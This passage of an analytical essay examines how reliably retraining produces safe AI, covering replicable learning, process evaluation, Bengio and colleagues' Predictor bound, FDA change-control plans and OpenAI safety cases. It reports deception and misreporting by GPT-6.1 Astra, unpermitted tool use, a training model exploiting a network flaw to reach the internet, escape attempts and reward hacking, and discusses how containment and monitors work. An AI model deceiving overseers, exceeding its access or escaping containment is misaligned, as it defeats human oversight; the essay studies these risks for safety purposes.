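Large neural networks lack the property that makes this work, because they learn their own features and training does not lead to a single best set of weights. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one initial weight could send an image classifier to a different basin, and rounding cannot make such distant solutions match. Even if two runs of a billion-weight network ended in the same basin, the grid argument above implies that their weights could differ by only about 10^-11 on average to keep the probability of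 any mismatch below 0.1. Using the same seed does not bring runs this close. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, differences in rounding alone changed how often a model admitted failure, even with the same seed and the same puzzles.

Eaton and colleagues therefore tried a looser method on two Atari games. They rounded the network's estimates of each action's value, then compared the actions chosen by networks trained with different seeds. Rounding made the networks agree more often, partly because many actions in these games have nearly the same value. But scores on Breakout were low, so the networks were often agreeing on the wrong actions. Adding regularisation, a penalty that limits how freely the network fits its data, restored the scores to about the usual level and kept the higher agreement.

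### Similar policies, or a short list of them

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires only that policies behave similarly, not that they match exactly. Its method relies on choosing actions randomly, with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), where Q is the action's estimated value. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the estimated values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.8 in one run, and 0.8 and 1.0 in another. At a temperature of 0.05, the first run's policy chooses the first action 98 per cent of the time and the second run's policy chooses it 2 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent. In general, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most twice the largest difference between the runs' value estimates, divided by the temperature. A high temperature makes the policies similar by making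 both choose almost at random.

The researchers therefore raise the temperature where the runs would disagree and lower it as the runs' estimates converge. The other run's estimates are unavailable during training, so the method trains two value estimators within the same run and uses the gap between them as a substitute for the gap between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of a hundred and roughly halved the variance in reward, but required modestly more training data. The substitute could fail if both estimators make the same mistake, which is possible because they learn from the same data. The formal guarantee assumes access to both runs' estimates, so it does not cover this version of the method.

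A guarantee can also allow several possible outputs but limit their number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm *k-list replicable* if, with high probability, every run returns a policy from a list of k policies that is determined only by the environment. The runs need not share a seed. Their algorithm keeps the list short by choosing the first action, in a fixed order, whose estimated value is within a randomly chosen tolerance of the best. Small errors in the estimates then rarely change the choice.

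A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 4^100, or about 10^60, possible policies. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the length of the list is about 40,000, ignoring a constant factor. They also prove that, for some problem of this size, any algorithm with sufficiently strict accuracy and reliability needs a list of length at least 67. The upper bound would be a useful guarantee for a developer who expects to change the seed, although it again depends on being able to enumerate the states.

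### Evaluating the process that makes the model

Replicable learning tries to make the training algorithm more stable. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes leaving the algorithm unchanged and measuring how often it produces a bad model. He uses *alignment process* to mean the complete program that trains a model and is supposed to make it behave as intended. People write this program before it trains any model.

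The evaluation would work as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over simulated environments. Each environment has its own synthetic training data, its own simulated actors and a program that decides whether the model has failed.
2. Draw an environment and run the whole alignment process in it, which produces a new model.
3. Let the model act in the simulation and record whether it fails.
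4. Repeat with fresh environments.

The environments can be very different. In Kalai's examples, the process produces a language model in one environment, produces a chess player in another, and runs on a simulated Mars in a third. The failure test can be anything a program can check, including unfair treatment or an AI taking control.

A simulation can run long enough to show consequences that would be dangerous or slow to observe in reality. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, cites an earlier analysis of bank lending in which a rule meant to equalise treatment in the short term could lead to unfairness in the long term. Testing the lending model on a fixed set of applications could miss that effect.

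Kalai says he based the idea loosely on a paper from 2021, when he was at Microsoft Research, but he does not name it. The most likely candidate in his dblp publication list is *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* by Garg, Kalai, Ligett and Wu, a 2020 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2021. The paper is about "probably approximately correct domain generalization". Domain generalisation means learning from several sources of data, such as several hospitals, to do well on a new one. A "probably approximately correct" guarantee means that the error is small with high probability.

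In the talk, Kalai describes the form of the theorem but not its details. If the process does not fail in any of many randomly drawn environments, that supports an upper limit on q, the probability that it fails in another one. The earlier sample-size bound for whole training runs applies directly, so 59 environments without a failure support an upper limit of 5 per cent on q.

That calculation assumes the developers settled on the process before the test. If they try 100 processes and keep one that never failed, it may have passed by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that no process with q above 5 per cent passes, they need (1 − 0.05)^n to be at most 0.05/100. This takes 149 environments for each process, or 328 if there are a million candidates. The number of environments grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the candidates must be fixed in advance. Developers who repair a process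 after seeing it fail need fresh environments to test the repaired version.

This guarantee holds the program and the distribution over environments fixed, while the data, the seed and the model's surroundings can vary. It therefore covers much more variation than retraining with ten new seeds on one dataset, provided the new environment comes from the same distribution.

### Is the real world one of the draws?

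The developer cares about one particular environment, the real world, which is not a draw from the simulator. Kalai acknowledges this problem and proposes designing a distribution broad enough for the real world to be a plausible draw from it. A single detailed simulation gives no guarantee if it gets something important wrong, but a wide range of simulations may still reveal the problem. He compares this to testing whether something works for him by trying it on many people, or even animals.

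This is a good argument for using many simulations, but it does not establish the guarantee for the real world. Suppose 299 environments without a failure support an upper limit of 1 per cent on q, but real users try to manipulate the model in a way that occurs in only 2 per cent of the simulated environments. If the process failed in half of those environments and nowhere else, q would still be only 1 per cent, yet the chance of failure in the real world could be 50 per cent.

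A broader distribution is more likely to include worlds like ours, but they may make up a smaller share of it. The developer would need about 3,000 environments to support a 5 per cent limit on failures within that 2 per cent group. If the simulator never produces such users, no number of environments is enough. *FairSense* acknowledges that the validity of its results likewise depends on how faithful its environment models are.

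The environments may also share faults that their designers have not noticed. For example, if one language model writes all the synthetic data, every environment will have that model's gaps. Drawing more environments would then give a more precise estimate of how often the process fails, but only for environments with those gaps.

Kalai calls the proposal expensive and says it must become more efficient before it is practical. Every environment requires a complete training run. At the earlier figure of £100,000 a run, 59 environments would cost £5.9 million and 3,000 would cost £300 million, excluding the simulations. He also warns that a simulator may be so strict that it rejects good processes, or too simple to reveal the failures that matter. Training smaller models would reduce the cost, but a process that produces harmless small models may still produce dangerous large ones, so the guarantee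 would apply only at the size tested.

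## A proposed bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor

Showing by experiment that bad training runs are rare takes a great many complete runs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show it mathematically instead. They propose an AI system that answers questions about the world, and they prove in a few lines a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous version of it. The limit is the product of two quantities that nobody can compute in practice, so its usefulness depends on the arguments for expecting that product to be small.

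### The Predictor and its target

The central part of the system, the *Predictor*, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true given x. Its target is a Bayesian *posterior*. One starts with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over causal models of the world and might, for example, favour models with short descriptions. One then conditions on a dataset D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

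Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine its answers, whatever effects those answers may have. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can compute it exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. The training loss J(Q) measures how far the Predictor's answers, Q, are from the posterior's, and is zero only if the two agree on every question.

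The dataset records most text as somebody's claim. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true, and whether the Earth is accelerating upwards is a separate question for the Predictor. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating what people say, including what they say to further their own goals. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not build one.

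### When a predictor counts as dangerous

The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of H, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, log[p/(1 − p)], by α or more. Suppose an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer.

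This guardrail can let bad answers through if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore judge the danger by the posterior's estimates instead of the Predictor's own. Let a(Q) be the increase in the log-odds of H, under the posterior, from deploying Q behind its guardrail instead of withholding every answer. Q is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds a second threshold, A.

The second threshold is necessary because small increases in risk can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds by 0.01, each would pass the guardrail, but together they could raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent. Even a perfect copy of the posterior could fail in this way, so the safety argument needs the further assumption that it does not.

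Bengio and colleagues intend the argument for harms that require many coordinated errors, and they exclude misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But the definition of "dangerous" depends only on the size of the risk, so it also includes a merely incompetent Predictor whose errors do enough harm.

### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose the Predictor predicts that a bank will probably fail, and this prediction leads customers to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. If developers rewarded predictions that came true after release, training could favour predictors that cause the events they predict.

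Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*. Nothing in training, including the choice of checkpoint, may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. If people later observe them, the observations can go into the dataset for another training run as ordinary records.

This is stricter than it looks for a company that retrains often, because the paper also rules out using deployment outcomes to select future Predictors. If a company releases five versions in a year and goes back to the one that worked best, it has selected on consequences, even if no single training run selected on them.

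Formally, the requirement is a symmetry condition. Suppose the prior treats a future coin toss as fair, and let σ swap heads and tails throughout the future while leaving the past unchanged. For a Predictor Q, let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the swapped question. Q and σQ must have the same loss, and training must be as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′. A training process that favoured Predictors whose answers lead to heads would break this symmetry.

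The symmetry gives only partial protection. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences the direction. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between up and down cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 as well. But it can steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection against a particular harm depends on how many such swaps turn that harm into a different outcome, and the paper does not analyse this.

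### Deriving the bound

Theorem 5.26 follows in four steps:

1. Sort all possible predictors into groups, so that those in a group have nearly the same loss.
2. Consider the predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training. Find the share of each group that is dangerous, and let R be the largest of these shares.
3. Let C be a number such that, at every training step, the dangerous share of each group is at most C times what it was in that group at initialisation.
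4. At a given step, let w be the fraction of training runs in a group. The probability that a run is dangerous is the sum, over all groups, of w times the group's dangerous share. Each share is at most C × R and the fractions w add up to 1, so

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here is an invented example with three groups.

| Loss | Fraction of trained runs | Dangerous share at initialisation | Dangerous share after training | Increase |
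|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-8 | 20-fold |
| Medium | 0.3 | 4 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^-7 | 1,000-fold |
| Low | 0.6 | 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-8 | 500-fold |

R is 10^-9 and C is 1,000, so the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous run to 10^-6. The true probability in this example is about 1.5 × 10^-7. The bound is higher because it multiplies the worst initial share by the worst increase, even though they come from different groups.

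Training can move every run from the high-loss group to the low-loss one without affecting C, which depends on whether training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. A tiny R gives little assurance without a limit on C. If R is 10^-9, the theorem's limit is 0.1 when C is 10^8, but when C is 10^9 it is 1, which rules nothing out.

The result is a retraining claim with δ = C × R, where a good model is one with a(Q) ≤ A. The claim applies to each training step separately, so the probability that a run is dangerous at some point during a million steps could be up to a million times higher. This matters if the developers look at the whole run before choosing a checkpoint.

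### What every run shares

The theorem fixes the dataset, the prior, the objective, the training algorithm, the distribution of initial weights, the harmful event and the two thresholds. The initial weights vary, as do the examples in each batch and any other random noise in training. The theorem therefore covers retraining with a new seed but not retraining on fresh data, which replicable learning and process evaluation allow.

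A flaw in the data or the prior can affect every run. Suppose the dataset contains no sign that a piece of medical advice is harmful. The posterior will then rate the advice as safe, and so will a well-trained Predictor and its guardrail. The theorem also defines danger using the posterior, so none of these Predictors would count as dangerous. Every run could therefore produce a Predictor that gives the harmful advice, even if C × R were one in a million.

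A different problem arises if the posterior recognises the harm but the guardrail lets too many small risks through. The posterior then counts as dangerous, and predictors very close to it generally do too. Nearly all of the lowest-loss group is therefore dangerous, so R is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require the prior and the data to be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them for the effects of deploying the Predictor. They think it would be difficult to steer the posterior towards a particular harm by selecting data, and very unlikely that this would happen by accident. Recording text as claims should help, because a planted falsehood is then evidence only that somebody said it. But they leave deliberate attempts to plant such data out of their analysis. Neutrality also doesn't prevent innocent gaps in the data, and they acknowledge that whether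 the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is a separate question.

### Are dangerous predictors rare at every loss level?

To show why R might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that vets the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a loss group make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

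Errors that share a cause can occur together far more often than such a calculation suggests. At least one of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models got every sentence with swapped subject and object wrong, because a model that ignores word order makes all of these errors. Similarly, a Predictor that ignores some sign of distress could approve thousands of harmful replies.

R also covers groups of very inaccurate predictors. An untrained Predictor whose answers are all close to 0.5 will estimate nearly the same probability of harm whether or not the system releases an answer, and the guardrail checks only the difference, so it will withhold nothing. Starting near 0.5, which Appendix B of the paper suggests is a cautious choice, is cautious only if the guardrail checks the estimated probability itself. If such a Predictor vets a harmful chatbot, most untrained predictors could be dangerous, and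 R would be close to 1. The appendix has a second version of the bound that avoids this problem by limiting the danger in each group separately and weighting the groups by how many trained runs they contain. A group that predictors leave during training then has little effect on the bound.

The appendix supports the claim of rarity with an argument from dimension. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each of the d questions it can answer. The loss fixes the length of the arrow. Suppose danger requires at least a share v of the squared length to lie along the m coordinates that matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is m/d, and the probability of a share of v or more, where v is above that average, is at most

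exp[−(d/2) D(m/d ‖ v)],

where D(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. (The paper prints m/d and v in the opposite order, which cannot be right. With d = 100, m = 2 and v = 0.5, the exact probability is 0.5^49, or about 2 × 10^-15, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^-28.)

Suppose 100 answers out of a million matter for the harm. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 1 per cent of its total squared error falls on those 100, the formula puts the chance of training one below 10^-2,000, and adding more questions lowers this limit further. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because d is astronomically large.

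However, whether an error is harmful probably depends on its size, not on its share of all the Predictor's errors. Suppose danger requires the squared errors on the 100 answers to be twice the average for all questions. The limit is then about 2 × 10^-7, and it stays the same if the number of questions rises from a million to a billion, because the extra questions do not change the errors on the 100. If danger requires squared errors ten times the average, the limit is about 10^-145. Greater accuracy therefore makes danger rarer, because harmful errors then have to be further above the average, but adding more questions does not necessarily make it rarer.

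These figures all assume that errors are equally likely in every direction. If the loss hardly penalises errors on the 100 answers, those errors may typically be twice the average. About half of the predictors could then meet the condition, instead of at most two in ten million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such predictors can stop being rare for this reason.

The appendix combines the argument from dimension with three corrections. The dangerous share of a group after training is at most

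exp[K + K₀ + log N − S].

S, the exponent from the dimension argument, is 15 when harm requires errors twice the average and 335 when it requires errors ten times the average. N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ corrects for an initialisation that favours dangerous predictors more than an even spread would, and K corrects for training that selects for them. Bengio and colleagues expect log N and K to be roughly proportional to m. If log N and K are both 100 and K₀ is zero, an S of 15 gives no useful bound, while an S of 335 gives a bound of about 2 × 10^-59. The bound can therefore remain useful after large corrections, but only for harms that require errors well above the average.

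### Does training leave them rare?

The theorem needs only a value of C and does not use consequence-invariance. The ban on rewarding consequences is a reason to expect C to be small. If nothing in training depends on the harm a predictor would do, training can concentrate on dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients. K measures the strongest such correlation. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for it by choosing a stand-in for the dangerous set and checking whether gradients or other quantities available to training predict which of several predictors with equal loss belong to it.

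Existing experiments show that a behaviour can change a great deal without any reward for changing it. In Feng and colleagues' runs from a single starting model, for example, the use of an unrewarded polite phrase drifted widely. The lack of a reward is therefore not enough to make C small. But dropping a polite phrase is much easier than carrying out a harmful plan, so these runs do not show that C is large for the harms in the paper.

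The theorem assumes that training never reaches predictors that had zero probability at initialisation. When developers fine-tune a single checkpoint, only one predictor is possible at initialisation, so any change to it breaks the assumption and they cannot use the bound as it stands. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model.

Bengio and colleagues say that the formal symmetry condition on training is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. They hope to design an objective that satisfies it by construction, and say they may eventually want a weaker condition. A symmetric objective may not be enough, because gradient descent changes weights that many statements share. A network could generalise differently from a sentence about heads than from one about tails because of how it represents the words.

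One objection is that training might produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing the harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, and they argue that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. They add that training on a fixed dataset gives an inner optimiser no reward for manipulating future data, and that the Predictor keeps no memory that could carry a plan from one question to the next.

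Their design also includes an *Explainer*, which proposes intermediate statements to support an answer. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. An inner optimiser would have to show up in these explanations or make errors that raise the loss. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may contain beliefs it cannot express as statements, so the explanations may be incomplete.

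The reply is right that only the answers can cause harm, but it assumes that coordinated errors are rare whatever produces them. An inner optimiser would be a shared cause of many errors, as ignoring word order was for the BERT models, so the share of predictors that contain one could be much larger than a count of separate errors suggests. If training is path-dependent, an inner optimiser that forms early could persist. If it made errors on only 100 of a million equally weighted questions, the effect on the average loss could be very small. The paper requires training to give extra weight to questions about harm, which would make such errors affect the loss more.

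Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of loss, and say that finding many would refute it. But a search can find many dangerous predictors even if they are a tiny share of all the predictors in those ranges. If the dangerous predictors come from ordinary training runs, they show that C × R is large, but not which factor makes it large. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find any would not establish that R is small.

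### Counting possible models

The case for a small R resembles the *counting arguments* about advanced AI, in which people infer what a trained system will probably be like from what most possible systems are like. In the usual, pessimistic version, very few possible goals are friendly to humans, so a superintelligent system will probably have an unfriendly one. Bengio and colleagues reach an optimistic conclusion because they count patterns of errors instead of goals, and very few of those patterns produce a coordinated harm.

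The LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety* objects to such reasoning with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The chance is undefined until someone says how to draw the chord, and the post argues that chances about a random AI system are likewise undefined until someone says how to pick the system.

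This objection does not apply to R, because R is defined using the random initialisation that the developers actually choose. It still partly applies to the argument from dimension, which starts from an even spread of errors that real networks need not have. The term K₀ is meant to account for the difference, but nobody has measured it.

One reader replied to the post that almost any reasonable way of sampling systems would make friendly goals very rare, unless someone built in specific information to favour them. The post's author answered by analogy that most sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, but natural selection makes legs common. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker as the sampling differs more from how developers really train systems. The reader agreed that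 the main task is to find out how training changes the odds.

Image classifiers show how large that change can be. After 64 passes through the training data, all of Jordan's classifiers labelled at least 93 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Fewer than one in 10^8,200 of the possible ways to label those images would be that accurate, so counting labellings would have made this result look impossible.

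This does not refute the theorem, which compares only predictors with the same loss. A fairer test would be to take random networks that happen to fit the training images as well as Jordan's did, and count how many also do well on new images. If most do, the initial distribution is enough to explain the success of trained networks. If few do, training must favour networks that generalise, and it might also favour dangerous predictors for reasons just as hard to foresee.

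### Estimating the odds of a random draw

Running this test by drawing random networks until enough of them fit the data would take far too long. Researchers at EleutherAI instead estimate the probability that random initialisation would land near a given network. They describe a *basin volume hypothesis*, that the odds of training reaching one kind of solution rather than another roughly equal the ratio of the volumes the two occupy in weight space. If this is true, random draws are a good guide to trained models, and C should be fairly small.

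The method starts from the network's weights and picks random directions. In each direction, it finds how far the weights can move before the KL divergence between the original and new outputs exceeds a set limit. It adds up the probability that random initialisation gives to the weights along that stretch, then averages over the directions. The researchers use this probability instead of ordinary volume because some directions may never change the outputs, which would make the volume infinite.

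They applied it to small networks that varied in depth, in the size of their weights and in the function each neuron computes. They did not find the smaller volumes that earlier work had led them to expect for deeper networks and larger weights. They also trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally shrank during training but did not predict well which networks would learn the task. For example, ReLU and GELU networks, named for the function their neurons compute, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually learned to solve new problems.

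This is weak evidence about the hypothesis, because it concerns one small task and how readily a network learns rather than which of several solutions it reaches. But it does not support the idea that volume alone can predict the result of training.

The estimates are also hard to make in high dimensions, and real networks have far more than 1,000 weights. Even in 1,000 dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further contributes about 21,000 times as much ordinary volume, so a random sample of directions can easily miss the ones that contribute most.

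Even a good estimate would cover only the region around one network, while R depends on all the dangerous predictors in a loss group. A developer could still compare an honest Predictor with one of the same loss that was deliberately trained to be dangerous. If the dangerous one's region were just as large, that would be some reason to doubt that R is tiny, unless there were vastly more honest regions than dangerous ones.

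## Approving a retrained system

A developer who cannot show that retraining usually produces a good model can still test each new model before anyone uses it. In the United States, makers of medical devices can agree on those tests with a regulator before they retrain. OpenAI runs its own tests on each new language model after training it, and in 2026 also began asking for a safety argument before training continues.

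### Advance permission for medical devices

A company that changes a medical device may have to apply again for permission to sell it. If the device contains a learned model, every retraining could require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets companies include a *predetermined change control plan* in the original application. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains, the company can later make the changes that the FDA authorised in the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025 and mentions an earlier version from December 2024.

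Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three parts of a plan:

1. The planned modifications to the software.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised an early device with such a plan, Caption Guidance, which is software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

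Suppose a company sells a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and wants to retrain it twice a year on photographs from new hospitals. Its plan would describe the new photographs, the training method, the test and the pass mark. It would also assess risks, such as missing more cancers on some skin types. The company could then give doctors a retrained model that passes the test without submitting a new application. Ballard Spahr, another law firm, says the exemption applies to each change the plan covers. The plan would not cover changing the program to recommend treatments as well.

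The arrangement can work even if some training runs fail, because the company releases only the models that pass. How well it works depends on the test and on how often training succeeds. Suppose the test passes 98 per cent of good models but also 5 per cent of bad ones, and let g be the share of training runs that give a good model. The share of passing models that are bad is then

0.05(1 − g) / [0.98g + 0.05(1 − g)].

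| Training runs that give a good model | Average number of runs until one passes | Passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 17% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

If a training recipe produces a bad model 30 per cent of the time, the test reduces the share of bad models reaching doctors to about 2 per cent. But if new data have left the recipe unable to produce good models, a company that keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually release a bad one. The company should record failed attempts because they are evidence about the model that passes. A plan could also require the company to stop and investigate if two models in a row fail the test. That would happen about 9 per cent of the time with the original recipe, and 90 per cent of the time if no run produced a good model.

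The table assumes that the test is equally likely to catch each bad model. In D'Amour and colleagues' example, if the test photographs contain the same surgical ink as the training photographs, every model that relies on the ink will pass.

### Successive language models

In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new model had become worse in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

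These results are good evidence about the model that OpenAI tested, but weak evidence about how often OpenAI's training produces a deceptive model. They also show why a developer cannot assume, as the replacement argument requires, that a new version is at least as good as the old one.

Developers usually change the data, the reinforcement learning or the size of the model between releases, so successive releases are not repeated runs of one recipe. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been more deceptive because of such a change, because of chance in training, or both. OpenAI would have to train each version several times to separate these explanations.

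The tests change between releases too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to find failures, but a later model may then do worse than an earlier one because the new tests catch failures the old ones missed. A fair comparison therefore requires running the new tests on the old model as well.

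The public record is also selective because developers release only the models they judge acceptable. The record of releases could be perfect even if many training runs failed. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI announced the decision.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which would make the base model one of the fixed facts. If the deception comes from the base model, new runs will tend to inherit it. If it arose during reinforcement learning, another run might avoid it by luck, since Feng and colleagues' runs from a single starting model differed widely in honesty. OpenAI could reasonably choose an honest model from several new runs, but some bad models would pass the test. As the table above shows, if only 20 per cent of runs are good, about one passing model in six is bad, even with a test that catches 95 per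 cent of bad models.

### A safety case for training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in terms of deployment in a given context and notes its history in safety-critical industries. The definition used by Anthropic, another developer of large language models, covers training as well as deployment. Anthropic says a safety case would ideally establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it doubts that anyone can guarantee safety mathematically.

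On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical part of the guidelines covers three kinds of safeguard:

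- *Alignment:* Developers should check the training data, and penalise models that earn reward by exploiting flaws in a task. They should also measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- *Containment:* Developers should isolate the model from outside systems and use checkpoints from the training run to search for ways out. They should also keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
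- *Monitoring:* A live system should detect misbehaviour, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

In thezvi's summary, colleagues should write down their objections before the run, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve it. The developer must also be able to pause the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Their claim is therefore only that a training run can continue without causing serious harm. A run could meet this standard and still produce a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, and the developer would then have to detect the deception before release.

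Containment makes such a claim easier to support than a claim about the finished model. Suppose 30 per cent of runs produce a model that tries to escape, and containment stops 99 per cent of these models. Then 0.3 per cent of runs lead to an escape, and this would rise only to 1 per cent if every run produced such a model. The developer therefore does not need to know exactly how much behaviour varies between runs.

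However, all the runs may share the same gap in the containment. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of the internet's address system and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Any run exposed to the same flaw could have ended in the same way. The "1 per cent" in the example might therefore be the chance that a gap exists, and if one does, every sufficiently capable model could get through it. Earlier runs without an escape are then weak evidence about a more capable model, which may find a gap that the others missed.

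thezvi would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. This would also give developers more data. In the example, 100 runs would include about 30 models that try to escape, but probably no successful escape. thezvi adds that even the complete guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

A developer also needs evidence before a large run begins. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. The smaller runs provide useful evidence about the safeguards, but weaker evidence about the large run, which uses a different recipe. Once the large run starts, its checkpoints provide more direct evidence. Behaviour can still change after a checkpoint, as it did in Feng and colleagues' runs, so the developer must keep monitoring throughout training.

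OpenAI's monitoring system at that time examined every token the model produced. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. The system added an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI could stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, though this does not shorten the time taken to decide to stop it.

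### From aspiration to practice

By 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each review considers the model with its safeguards and the access it will have. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behaviour once it has wider access. Evidence that was enough to continue training may therefore not be enough for release.

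InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross set capability thresholds. OpenAI would define these thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

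Perplexity may help to decide when a company needs new evidence, but it cannot show that a retrained model is as honest as the last one. If a company retrains without crossing a threshold, a rule based on capability alone would not require it to reassess the model. OpenAI also does not settle how anyone would enforce the thresholds, whereas a medical device maker needs the FDA to agree to its plan.

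### Updates with a guarantee

The approaches so far rely on testing the new model or containing it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a way to guarantee some of its behaviour before the update happens. In Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, the starting point is a trained model with weights w and a score φ that is low when the model behaves well. For example, φ could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update method M takes the weights and a new dataset D′, and returns a change to the weights. It is *δ-safe* if, for every possible D′,

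E[φ(w + M(w, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

The average is over inputs x and correct answers y from the original task. Here δ is the failure rate tolerated within one model, written as ε in the retraining claim.

The definition covers any new data, including data an attacker has chosen. The new dataset could be empty, so the original model must already meet the limit. A method that never changes the model is δ-safe, so the difficulty is in allowing useful changes.

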